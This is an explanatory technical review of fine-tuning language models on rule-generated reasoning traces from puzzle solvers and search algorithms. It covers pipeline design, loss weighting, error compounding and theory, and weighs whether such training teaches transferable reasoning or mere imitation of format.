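# Fine-tuning language models on rule-generated reasoning traces: transferable reasoning or imitation of format?

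## What the model is trained on and what is in dispute

Fine-tuning on rule-generated reasoning traces means training a language model on worked solutions that an ordinary computer program wrote. The program solves puzzles by fixed rules and prints each step. Researchers then adjust the model until it produces similar text for puzzles outside the training set. The trained models often answer these new puzzles correctly, but what they have learned is in dispute. A model could improve by learning to solve the puzzles or by learning something much shallower about how solutions look.

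A reasoning trace is the text of the intermediate steps that come before a final answer. A solver program can generate one for a puzzle set on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says, "Bob and I are both knaves." The program first assumes that Ann is a knight. Her statement would then be true and she would be a knave, which is a contradiction, so Ann is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so at least one of the two is a knight, and that must be Bob. Knights and Knaves puzzles form a problem family, meaning all the problems that one generator makes under one set of rules.

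### How the training works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It produces text by choosing a token, adding it to the end and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

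Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text on a huge scale, producing a pretrained base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, the training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on many reasoning traces. Fine-tuning may therefore bring out an existing ability, and a higher score afterwards does not show that the ability is new.

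Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given target texts, token by token. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, define the quantity that training pushes down (the loss) as an average over the training set. For a single example it comes to

$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

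Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the target text, $T$ its length in tokens and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to the target token $y_t$ given the question and all earlier target tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. In reasoning SFT, the target is $y = [r; a]$, a trace $r$ followed by an answer $a$, while in answer-only training it is $a$ alone.

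Under this formula, the model may learn only shallow patterns. Every token has the same weight in the sum, so each token of a stock phrase repeated in every trace counts as much as a token that records a decision. During training, the model also predicts each token from the program's correct preceding text, but at test time it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

At each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how each parameter affects the loss and shifts all the parameters slightly. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the learning rate as the multiplier that controls the size of those shifts. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models on 100,000 addition problems for 5,000 steps of 32 problems each, a total of 160,000 problems, or 1.6 epochs.

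Reinforcement learning (RL) uses no target texts. The model makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL without any SFT, sampling 16 attempts per question. It rewarded a correct final answer and the required layout, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Chu and colleagues summarized one view of how the methods differ as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

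### Who writes the traces

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort training traces by whether people, solvers or language models wrote them. Traces written by people are expensive. DeepSeek's researchers also argued that a model trained to imitate human traces can perform no better than those examples, and that people often leave out the reflection and checking that a learner would need.

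A model-written trace is a sample from another language model. Developers often keep it only if its final answer is correct, but this filter does not check the steps.

A rule-generated trace comes from a solver, a search algorithm or a template rather than a language model. Once the program exists, producing more traces takes almost no effort, and each step follows the rules by construction. Because the rules are explicit, a second program can check the trained model's output line by line. For example, *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) has 62,231 logic puzzles in 94 varieties with step-by-step solutions, and for its test set of 300 puzzles, a program can check every intermediate state of the board.

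The remaining work is writing the solver. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) worked backwards from the problems in nine puzzle and calculation tasks to programs that solve them. Five of the programs reached at least 98% accuracy. The one for cryptarithms, equations in which symbols stand for digits, answered about 71%.

The main advantage of rule-generated traces for testing what models learn is probably experimental control. A researcher can enlarge the puzzles, change one rule, or pair a puzzle with another puzzle's trace, and know exactly what changed. No one can make such precise edits to pages of reasoning written by a language model.

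### From scratchpads to model-written traces

The method predates today's reasoning models. In 2021, Nye and colleagues at MIT and Google wrote out the steps of long addition as text and called them a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the target text records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. They fine-tuned pretrained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and also tested them on nine- and ten-digit numbers. On these longer numbers, accuracy rose steadily with model size for models trained with scratchpads, while models trained to give only the answer failed completely.

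They also further trained a scratchpad-trained model to answer directly. The earlier scratchpad training did not help significantly, which suggests that much of the gain came from writing the steps out at test time. They hoped that scratchpad use would prove "a transferable skill", so that a model might apply its long addition when evaluating polynomials, but left that to future work.

Two 2024 projects moved from arithmetic to search, where a solver must try options and abandon bad ones. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on logs of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The puzzles were mazes and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto marked squares. On 200 unseen Sokoban puzzles, a model with 45 million parameters trained on logs found an optimal solution 90.8% of the time,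 compared with 86.8% for a model of the same size trained only on solutions. In mazes, the advantage was largest when training data were scarce.

The team then had the model generate shorter logs and fine-tuned it on those. The result, Searchformer, reached 93.7% with 26.8% fewer search steps than A\*. By then the model had written some of the training traces, so the project's best-known figures do not come from training on rule-generated traces alone.

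In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Twelve rule-based search strategies generated 500,000 logs, of which only about 57% reached the target. "Correct by construction" therefore means that the steps in a log obey the rules, even if the log never reaches a solution. A model trained on these logs solved 51.27% of problems with new input numbers, compared with 25.73% for a model trained only on the shortest correct paths. Programs generated both sets of traces, so the comparison isolates the value of showing the search, including its dead ends.

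Both projects trained networks from scratch on puzzle text rather than fine-tuning a pretrained language model. This makes the experiments clean, but they cannot show how training on the same logs would affect a model that has already learned language and mathematics.

From 2025 most of the attention shifted to traces generated by larger models. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models made their long traces visible to users, which, according to *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), made it possible to train small models on them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the projects that followed, which typically used supervised fine-tuning on mathematics or programming problems with validated R1 traces. Guha and colleagues used up to 1.2 million examples, with traces from the model QwQ-32B, and their 7-billion-parameter model scored 53% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

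They also tried many ways to filter out bad answers, and none improved the results significantly. This counts somewhat against the idea that the training works because the traces are correct. But it is weak evidence about rule-generated traces, because the filters evaluated whole answers and no program could verify the steps.

### Three readings of the same improvement

Suppose a fine-tuned model solves puzzles it used to fail. The format reading is that it has learned the wording and layout of the traces without carrying out the procedure they record. The procedure reading is that it carries out the procedure, but only for the puzzle family it trained on. The transfer reading is that it has learned something, such as testing an assumption and dropping it after a contradiction, that also helps with puzzle families it never trained on.

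Fluent traces whose conclusions do not follow from their own lines are evidence of format imitation. Patel found an example in which the model had to find a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then wrote on the same line that nothing matched. Across all the cryptarithm traces, the arithmetic was right on 97–100% of lines, but the verdicts about which candidates to drop were right only 16–57% of the time. The training traces came from a solver and contained no such errors.

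If the model has learned the procedure, the steps it generates should pass a program's check, even when the puzzles are longer or worded differently. Showing transfer requires a gain on other families of problems that is larger than training on the format alone would give.

The literature is split on whether this training teaches transferable reasoning or imitation of format. Yu and colleagues, whose survey covers SFT on long traces in general, report an experiment in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. But they also cite evidence that models trained on traces can combine simple learned skills to solve more complex problems. They define reasoning SFT as making the model capture genuine problem-solving rather than surface correlations, yet their later chapters treat whether it does so as an open question.

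### Tests at growing distance from the training data

A test is in distribution if its problems come from the same source as the training problems, and out of distribution if they differ in some stated way. The table lists the usual tests by how far they are from the training problems, using a model trained on Knights and Knaves as the example, and shows what each reading predicts.

| Test | Example | Format reading | Procedure reading | Transfer reading |
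|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances | New puzzles from the same generator | Accuracy may be high | High | High |
| Reworded instances | Knights and knaves become saints and rogues | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Harder instances | Eight islanders instead of three | Falls | Holds, apart from slips in longer traces | Holds, apart from slips in longer traces |
| Changed rules | Some islanders alternate between truth and lies | Falls | Falls | Holds at least in part |
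| New family | Countdown, or school mathematics | No gain beyond layout | No gain beyond layout | Gain |

The predictions are rougher than they look in a table. Harder instances need longer traces, so small error rates compound over more steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 50-step trace without error about 61% of the time and a 200-step trace about 13% of the time. A sharp fall in accuracy on large puzzles is therefore compatible with the model having learned a real but imperfect procedure.

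A gain on a new family can mislead in the opposite direction. Nye and colleagues gave a model three example traces of running programs and asked for another, without fine-tuning it. The model kept using the variable name `v0` in the last line, where the format required `output`. Its accuracy was roughly zero under strict scoring, but 26.5% when they looked for the result under `v0` instead. Training that taught only the right name would have looked like a large improvement in reasoning.

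Studies also differ in which training methods they test. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model post-trained only on constraint puzzles. After training, the model solved more problems at least once in several attempts, both on larger grids, which are harder instances of the puzzles, and on hard mathematics, which is a new family of problems. But the training combined SFT with RL, so the improvement on mathematics is not evidence that SFT alone transfers.

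### Why accuracy on fresh instances cannot decide

Answer accuracy on fresh instances is the easiest thing to measure and is most often reported as the main result, but it can be high under all three readings. A model that follows the procedure will get the answers right, and so will one with broader reasoning ability. A model that only imitates the format may also get them right if it reaches the answer through some regularity in the generator's puzzles rather than through the steps it writes. This is easier with small puzzles. Two islanders allow only four possible answers, so random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

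The base model's score also matters. In Patel's study, the hidden test problems came from the same generators as the training problems, and the fine-tuned model scored about 99% or better on four of the nine tasks. On one of these, writing Roman numerals, the base model already scored 95.9%, so there was hardly anything left to teach. On another, a substitution cipher, it scored 30.6%. The improvement on the cipher shows that training had an effect, but the final score alone doesn't show what the model learned.

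Kambhampati and colleagues report on transformers trained to solve mazes with A\* logs, whose output a program can check step by step. Valid traces and correct answers were only loosely connected, especially on mazes unlike those in training. The researchers then trained more models on swapped traces, which were well-formed logs from a different maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the traces were correct and when all were swapped, and dipped only when the training set mixed the two. A model trained only on swapped traces could hardly have learned from them how to search the right maze, yet one could not have told this from its accuracy on new mazes.

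## How a solver's steps become training text

A pipeline for rule-generated traces usually has four parts: a generator that creates problems, a solver that finds the answers, a module that turns solution steps into text, and a checker that can parse a trained model's output. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) built such a pipeline for Knights and Knaves puzzles.

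### From a puzzle to a written trace

Their generator takes the number of islanders and a limit on how complicated the statements may be, then picks a random statement for each islander. A statement either gives someone's role or joins simpler statements with "and", "or", "not", "if" or "if and only if". The program stores the statements as nested code. Names come later from a list, and the English wording comes from 18 templates.

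The solver works by brute force. It goes through every way of assigning roles, which for eight islanders means 2⁸ = 256 assignments, and looks for those that satisfy

$$(B_1 \Leftrightarrow S_1) \land (B_2 \Leftrightarrow S_2) \land \dots \land (B_N \Leftrightarrow S_N).$$

Here $B_i$ means that islander $i$ is a knight, and $S_i$ is what that islander said. The formula holds when every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false. The pipeline keeps a puzzle only if exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, which happens for about 30% of random eight-person puzzles.

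People rarely solve these puzzles by listing all the assignments, so Xie and colleagues wrote a second program, the Reasoner, to produce steps that resemble a human solution. It takes the islanders one at a time, assumes a role for each and tests the statements against the roles assumed so far. If both roles fail for someone, it goes back to the last islander who still has an untried role. The trace records this procedure rather than the one the pipeline used to find the answer.

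In one of their two-person puzzles, Ella says that she or Penelope is a knight. Penelope says that Ella is a knave if and only if Penelope is a knight, which is true exactly when the two have different roles. The table shows the Reasoner's moves, the sentences they become (slightly shortened) and the logic behind each.

| Move | Sentence in the trace | Logic, which the trace leaves out |
|---|---|---|
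| Ella = knight: no conflict | Assume Ella is a knight. | Her claim is then true, as a knight's must be. |
| Penelope = knight: conflict | Penelope cannot be a knight: this contradicts her own claim. | Both would be knights, so her claim would be false. |
| Penelope = knave: conflict | Penelope cannot be a knave: this contradicts her own false claim. | The roles would differ, so a knave would have told the truth. |
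| Back up | No options are left for Penelope, so reconsider Ella. | Only Ella's role can still change. |
| Ella = knave: no conflict | Assume Ella is a knave. | Her claim can still turn out false. |
| Penelope = knight: conflict | Penelope cannot be a knight: this contradicts Ella's false claim. | Ella's claim would be true. |
| Penelope = knave: no conflict | Assume Penelope is a knave. This gives a solution. | Both claims are false, as knaves' claims must be. |

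A conclusion listing both roles completes the training target. A five-person puzzle from the same pipeline takes 13 such steps.

In this format, the verdict comes before the reason. A line that accepts a role starts with "Assume", and a line that rejects it starts with the islander's name and "cannot". The model therefore has to determine the verdict before it writes the first word of the line, and it cannot use the explanation that follows to do so.

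Xie and colleagues' main accuracy figures measure only whether the model's conclusion gave every islander the right role. Steps are easier to check when the trace is closer to code.

### The log of a search

A\* finds a shortest path through a maze by repeatedly extending the most promising cell it has reached. It scores each cell by

$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of moves from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the number still to go. For mazes the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. An open list holds cells that A\* has reached but not yet extended, and a closed list holds those it has finished with. In each round, A\* moves the open cell with the lowest $f$ to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list.

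Lehnert and colleagues recorded every change to these lists as a line of text, much as a program-execution trace records changes to variables. "Create" adds a cell to the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. Two coordinates follow, then $g$ and $h$, each marked with a "c" for cost. Take a three-by-three maze with the start at (0, 0), the goal at (2, 0) and walls at (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Its log is:

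```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
create 2 1 c3 c1
close  2 1 c3 c1
create 2 0 c4 c0
close  2 0 c4 c0
```

The path follows, one cell per line. At the seventh line, two cells are open, (0, 2) with $f$ = 2 + 4 = 6 and (1, 1) with $f$ = 2 + 2 = 4. A\* closes (1, 1) because its $f$ is lower, and never returns to (0, 2). The log contains the four costs, but not the sums or the comparison. To write the seventh line reliably, a model has to work these out without writing them down.

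When two cells tie, A\* needs a further rule. Lehnert and colleagues made one dataset that broke ties by a fixed rule and another that broke them at random. Each maze has a single correct log under the fixed rule, so they could grade a model by exact match. If ties are broken at random, a maze may have many correct logs, and grading needs a program that can parse the format.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues wrote such a program for 30-by-30 mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). It replays a generated log using its own open and closed lists. A log fails if, for example, it enters a wall, creates a cell that does not touch the last closed one, closes a cell that is not open, or ends with a path other than the one its steps lead to. The researchers did not check whether the search was optimal, so a log can pass even if A\* would not have produced it.

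### One quantity per sentence

Arithmetic word problems can be worded more like ordinary language and still be checked. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced iGSM, which generates problems in the style of school mathematics. All its arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, and 21 + 18 gives 16 instead of 39. This keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in the logic.

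Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give an example problem about animals. Each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has two walruses. The facts appear in random order, and the question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. The trace begins "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18" and introduces each later quantity in a sentence of the same form.

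| Quantity | Letter | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

The last two quantities are not in the problem. A model has to infer that glands and ilea are both organs and that it must multiply organs per manatee by manatees per marsh. The walruses are a distraction and don't appear in the trace.

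The generator first builds a graph of which quantities depend on which others, then writes the problem from that graph. It writes the solution without any search, by selecting the quantities the question requires and putting each one after its inputs. Because it has the whole graph, it can also keep training and test problems apart. Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template by removing the numbers and names, then tested only on templates absent from training. Even their medium-difficulty set has at least 7 billion templates for problems of 15 operations, far too many for a small model to memorize.

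The checker that Puduppully and colleagues describe accepts a trace only if every letter is defined before it is used, each definition uses exactly the inputs in the graph, the arithmetic is right, and the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Writing A + w for the manatee's organs fails because the graph has Q as the input, even though A and Q are both 21. But the checker does not test which operation combines the inputs, so a trace that subtracts where it should add can count as valid and still give a wrong answer.

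### Which tokens count in training

For training, a program joins the question, trace and answer into one sequence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Developers usually leave the question out of the loss, because the aim is to solve puzzles rather than to write them. With a mask $m_t$ that is 1 for tokens of the trace and answer and 0 for the rest, one can write the SFT loss as an average over the unmasked tokens:

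$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The model still receives the masked tokens as context, but its predictions of them do not count toward the training loss. Xie and colleagues masked everything up to and including the phrase "Let's think step by step".

Dividing by $\sum_t m_t$ is also a choice. *VCORE* (2025) divides, which gives every example the same total weight. Other researchers sum the losses without dividing, so a 600-token trace counts twice as much as a 300-token one. Since harder puzzles tend to have longer traces, summing shifts training towards them.

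If a 300-token trace is followed by a 10-token answer and both count towards the loss, the answer carries about 3% of it, assuming all tokens are equally hard to predict. Shi, Kou and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) that this imbalance makes models neglect the answer. They used existing collections of worked solutions rather than solver output. After ordinary SFT, they trained further on the answer tokens alone, with the trace still visible, and reported an average gain of about 5% on a score that combines accuracy and formatting. When they trained on the answer tokens alone from the start, an 8-billion-parameter model formatted 59% of its outputs correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with almost 100% when the trace also counted. Evidently, much of what the model learned from the trace tokens was layout.

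The 3% is a share of the weight, not of the learning. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that tokens the model already predicts confidently produce only small updates. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, so a token at 0.5 gets fifty times the push of a token at 0.99. Stock phrases dominate the early updates, but the model learns them quickly. Most of the remaining push then comes from tokens it finds hard, such as the first word of a Knights and Knaves verdict. The answer itself may be easy by then, since it mostly repeats roles that the trace has already settled. With equal weighting, the model learns format first but can still learn more afterwards.

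### How errors add up over a long trace

Small error rates compound over tokens just as they do over steps. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, the chance that 300 tokens contain no error is $p^{300}$:

$$0.999^{300} \approx 0.74, \qquad 0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln p$. For a success rate of one half, this length is 69 steps at a per-step accuracy of 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes it ten times longer. When further training suddenly lets a model solve large puzzles, the model may be carrying out the same procedure slightly more accurately.

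Real models depart from these assumptions. A wrong word in a stock phrase may do no harm, and errors tend to cluster at a few difficult steps. *LEAD* (2026) measured this clustering in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle of moving pieces past each other, by sampling 50 solutions for each move. One step with an accuracy of 0.5 lowers the chance of a correct solution more than hundreds of easy steps do.

Errors also lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and told them which values to add to a running total, so that no planning was needed. The more mistakes the researchers inserted into earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and using a larger model did not remove the effect. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected. None of these models had been fine-tuned on solver traces, but a transformer trained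 on Sudoku solutions showed a similar pattern, in which one wrong digit made later mistakes more likely.

Models can still learn to reproduce long traces accurately. On more than 90% of test mazes, the models that Lehnert and colleagues trained on fixed-tie logs reproduced thousands of tokens without an error. For a 2,000-token log, that success rate requires an average accuracy of about 99.995% per token.

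Training may make errors harder to recover from because the model practises only on correct preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. Suppose that in Ella's puzzle the model favours "Assume" where the solver wrote "Penelope cannot". Training penalizes that one prediction and continues from the solver's sentence. At test time the wrong word stays, and the model has to continue from an impossible assignment. The training set contains no examples of this or of how to recover from it.

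Traces with backtracking do not close this gap. When a solver writes "Assume Ella is a knight" and the assumption fails, it has still followed the rules. A false verdict would break them, so a correct solver never writes one.

The training loss can hide the problem because it measures only predictions that follow correct text. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a model trained on modified A\* traces for a number task like Countdown. The loss looked stable, but the model's own traces contained arithmetic errors, inconsistent states and repeated operations. The researchers then added a phase of training on random but valid exploration before the A\* training. The stated result of a move matched its arithmetic 93% of the time after this first phase, and 95% after further training on A\* solutions.

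### Choices in writing the trace

The same solver can produce very different training text, depending partly on how much work goes into each step. Ye and colleagues split every calculation into operations on two numbers, so that 12 + 13 + 7 takes two steps. Smaller steps make the trace longer but can make the model more accurate. If a model gets a large step right 95% of the time, and each of five smaller steps right 99.9% of the time, splitting the large step into those five raises the success rate to about 99.5%. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) instead leaves out steps at random, which makes the traces harder to follow and is meant to encourage generalization.

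A trace can also be minimal, containing only the steps the solution needs (as in iGSM), or exploratory, with failed attempts left in (as in Knights and Knaves). A third approach avoids guessing, so it has no failed attempts to record. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a program solves puzzles about who lives on which floor by keeping a set of possible floors for each person. It narrows these sets clue by clue and writes each deduction in ordinary language.

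A longer trace can be better training text than a shorter correct one. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained a 28.5-million-parameter transformer from scratch to find the lowest-weight paths through small layered graphs. A program wrote all the traces. In the efficient traces, the search worked through the graph layer by layer, taking 33 steps on average. In the inefficient ones, it followed one route as deep as it could and went back whenever it found a lower-weight route to a node, taking 58 steps on average. With the same number of training tokens, the inefficient traces gave better results, even though the model saw about a third fewer graphs.

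The researchers attribute this to the fact that a depth-first step usually builds on the line just before it, which makes the next token easier to predict. Consistent with this, the model trained on these traces was more confident in its predictions. Length alone does not explain the result, since writing every efficient step twice made performance slightly worse. The vocabulary was artificial and the model tiny, so the ranking may not hold for a pretrained language model, though it agrees with the advantage that search logs had over shortest solutions in Countdown.

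A trace format can look useless because of how the model picks its tokens, which has nothing to do with training. Alberghi and colleagues also trained on traces that skipped steps at random and returned to them later. When the model always chose the most likely token, it fell into loops and found the best path only 18% of the time. That figure rose to 81% when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

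The order of the steps can matter more than their number. The clearest demonstration comes from *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, in which Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a 42-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 1.8 million Sudoku puzzles. Each step specified a row, a column and a digit, and the loss excluded the digits given in the puzzle. The researchers varied only the order in which the solution filled the empty cells.

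| Order of cells in training | Puzzles solved completely |
|---|---|
| Random | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 7.2% |
| The order in which a solver filled them | 87.2% |

All three versions contain the same digits, but in a fixed order the first empty cell may depend on dozens of others, which the model has to work out before writing anything. The solver instead fills whichever cell is easiest to deduce, and each new digit makes later ones easier. When Shah and colleagues told the solver-trained model which cell to fill next, it got 99% of the digits right, so most of its mistakes without this help came from choosing the wrong cell.

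An earlier Sudoku study excluded puzzles that its solver could not finish without guessing. Later Sudoku traces include the guesses. The traces in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) list the candidates at each guess, mark any cell with no candidates left, and then record the backtracking. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) replaces complex human strategies with basic rules, numbered guesses and a "dead end" marker, and reports faster learning.

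A useful order of steps can still be partly random. The solver in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) always makes the simplest kind of deduction first, but picks at random when several of that kind are available. This keeps the logical order while preventing the model from relying on a fixed sequence of cells.

Wording involves a similar trade-off. Fixed sentences are easy to check, but they also make it easy for a model to produce convincing text without working through the problem. Varying the text removes some shortcuts. For example, iGSM assigns each quantity a random upper- or lower-case letter from a set of 52, so no letter can stand for a particular quantity across problems. But random choices also add noise to the loss. No model can predict them, so each new letter adds almost 4 to the summed loss however well the model reasons. Loss values from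 differently worded traces are therefore not directly comparable.

Finally, a trace can state a choice without the reasoning that led to it. Five of the seven strategies in the solver that Shah and colleagues used rule out candidates without filling a cell, so the training text doesn't include them. The iGSM traces also omit the reason the walruses are irrelevant. A model that learns from such traces has to do the missing reasoning internally, and a program that checks the written steps cannot verify whether it did.

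Some solvers choose an action without giving reasons for it. *LeAct* (2026) starts from programs that give the best action in each situation, then uses a language model to propose the missing reasoning and scores the proposals. The traces are therefore written by a model, although the actions come from a solver.

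## Theoretical results on learning from written steps

When a trace leaves out reasoning, the model has to do the missing computation between one token and the next. The amount it can do there is limited because a transformer uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token, regardless of the puzzle's size. Writing a step down gets around this limit. The step becomes part of the input, so the model can build on it with another pass through all its layers.

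### What steps let a transformer compute

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a layer works on all positions in parallel, much like one level of a circuit. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length and the depth, the longest chain of gates, stays constant.

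*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that constant-depth transformers need written steps to solve some problems, such as finding the final order of five cups in a row after many swaps. The proof assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows. With written steps, the model can record the order after each swap, so each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap. More generally, T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates.

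The number of written steps also affects what a transformer can compute. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows logarithmically with input length adds little, while a number proportional to input length lets a transformer recognize any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. Further steps continue to add power. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that some problems are solvable with about $n^{1.01}$ steps on inputs of length $n$ but not with about $n$. If a solver does a lot of serial work without writing it down, its trace can therefore be too terse for a model of fixed depth to reproduce that work on large enough puzzles, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

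In the positive results, theorists prove that suitable parameters exist by constructing them by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this does not show that transformers can learn to use the steps effectively. The TC0 limit also does not explain every failure of answer-only training. Long addition is in TC0, yet the answer-only models that Nye and colleagues trained could not add numbers longer than those in the training set.

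### Why a rule is easier to find with steps

Parity is a cleaner example of a rule that is easy to represent and hard to find. Suppose the input is five bits and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input 0 1 0 1 0, the secret bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. An answer-only example gives the model just that 0, while a trace gives the running parity after each secret bit, which is 0, 1, 0.

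Suppose the answer is the parity of 10 secret bits in a 30-bit input, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. A learner that sees only answers and knows nine of the secret positions still predicts no better than chance, because the tenth bit flips the answer half the time. Training by small adjustments therefore gets no signal that a guess is partly right, and there are 30,045,015 possible sets. If the learner also sees a written trace, it can find the first position by comparing the first trace bit with each of the 30 input bits, since it equals one of them. Each later trace bit brings in one more position, so finding the whole set takes at most 300 comparisons.

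Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, proved that training on written steps can reduce the number of examples a simplified transformer needs to learn parity. A one-layer model can represent the parity function without any steps. But if a model with limited memory learns from answers alone, in a constant number of passes through the data, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of secret bits that determine the answer. With traces, the number is roughly proportional to the input length. They found the same contrast when training four-layer transformers on 30-bit inputs.

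Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single parameter update if it trains on correct intermediate steps. Their traces combine the secret bits in pairs, then repeatedly combine the results in pairs. The result is limited because they gave the model the operation for combining two bits, and training only had to find which positions to combine. The difficulty of learning parity without steps is also specific to this kind of training. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the secret set from about as many answer-only examples as there are bits.

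The secret positions are the same in training and testing, so a model with a perfect score has learned a procedure for only one secret set and would perform at chance on most others. The parity results strongly support the claim that traces make a procedure learnable, but they provide no evidence of transfer.

### How many traces a learner needs

Parity is one function, and a more general theory asks how the number of examples depends on the length of the trace. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, assume that a single fixed rule writes every token, each time from the text so far, and that the last of $T$ tokens is the answer. For tokens that are single bits, they proved that these numbers of examples are enough:

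$$m_{\text{answers}} = O\!\left(\frac{T d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad m_{\text{traces}} = O\!\left(\frac{d \log T \, \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error rate and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of drawing an unlucky training set. The VC dimension $d$ measures the flexibility of the class of candidate rules. It is the largest number of inputs for which every possible pattern of outputs is matched by some rule in the class. When traces grow from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the term with $T$ becomes 100 times larger for learning from answers but only doubles for learning from traces.

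*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines why long traces do not need many more examples than short ones, even though a single wrong token spoils the whole trace. The same rule generates every token, so a longer trace contains more examples of the rule as well as more chances to go wrong.

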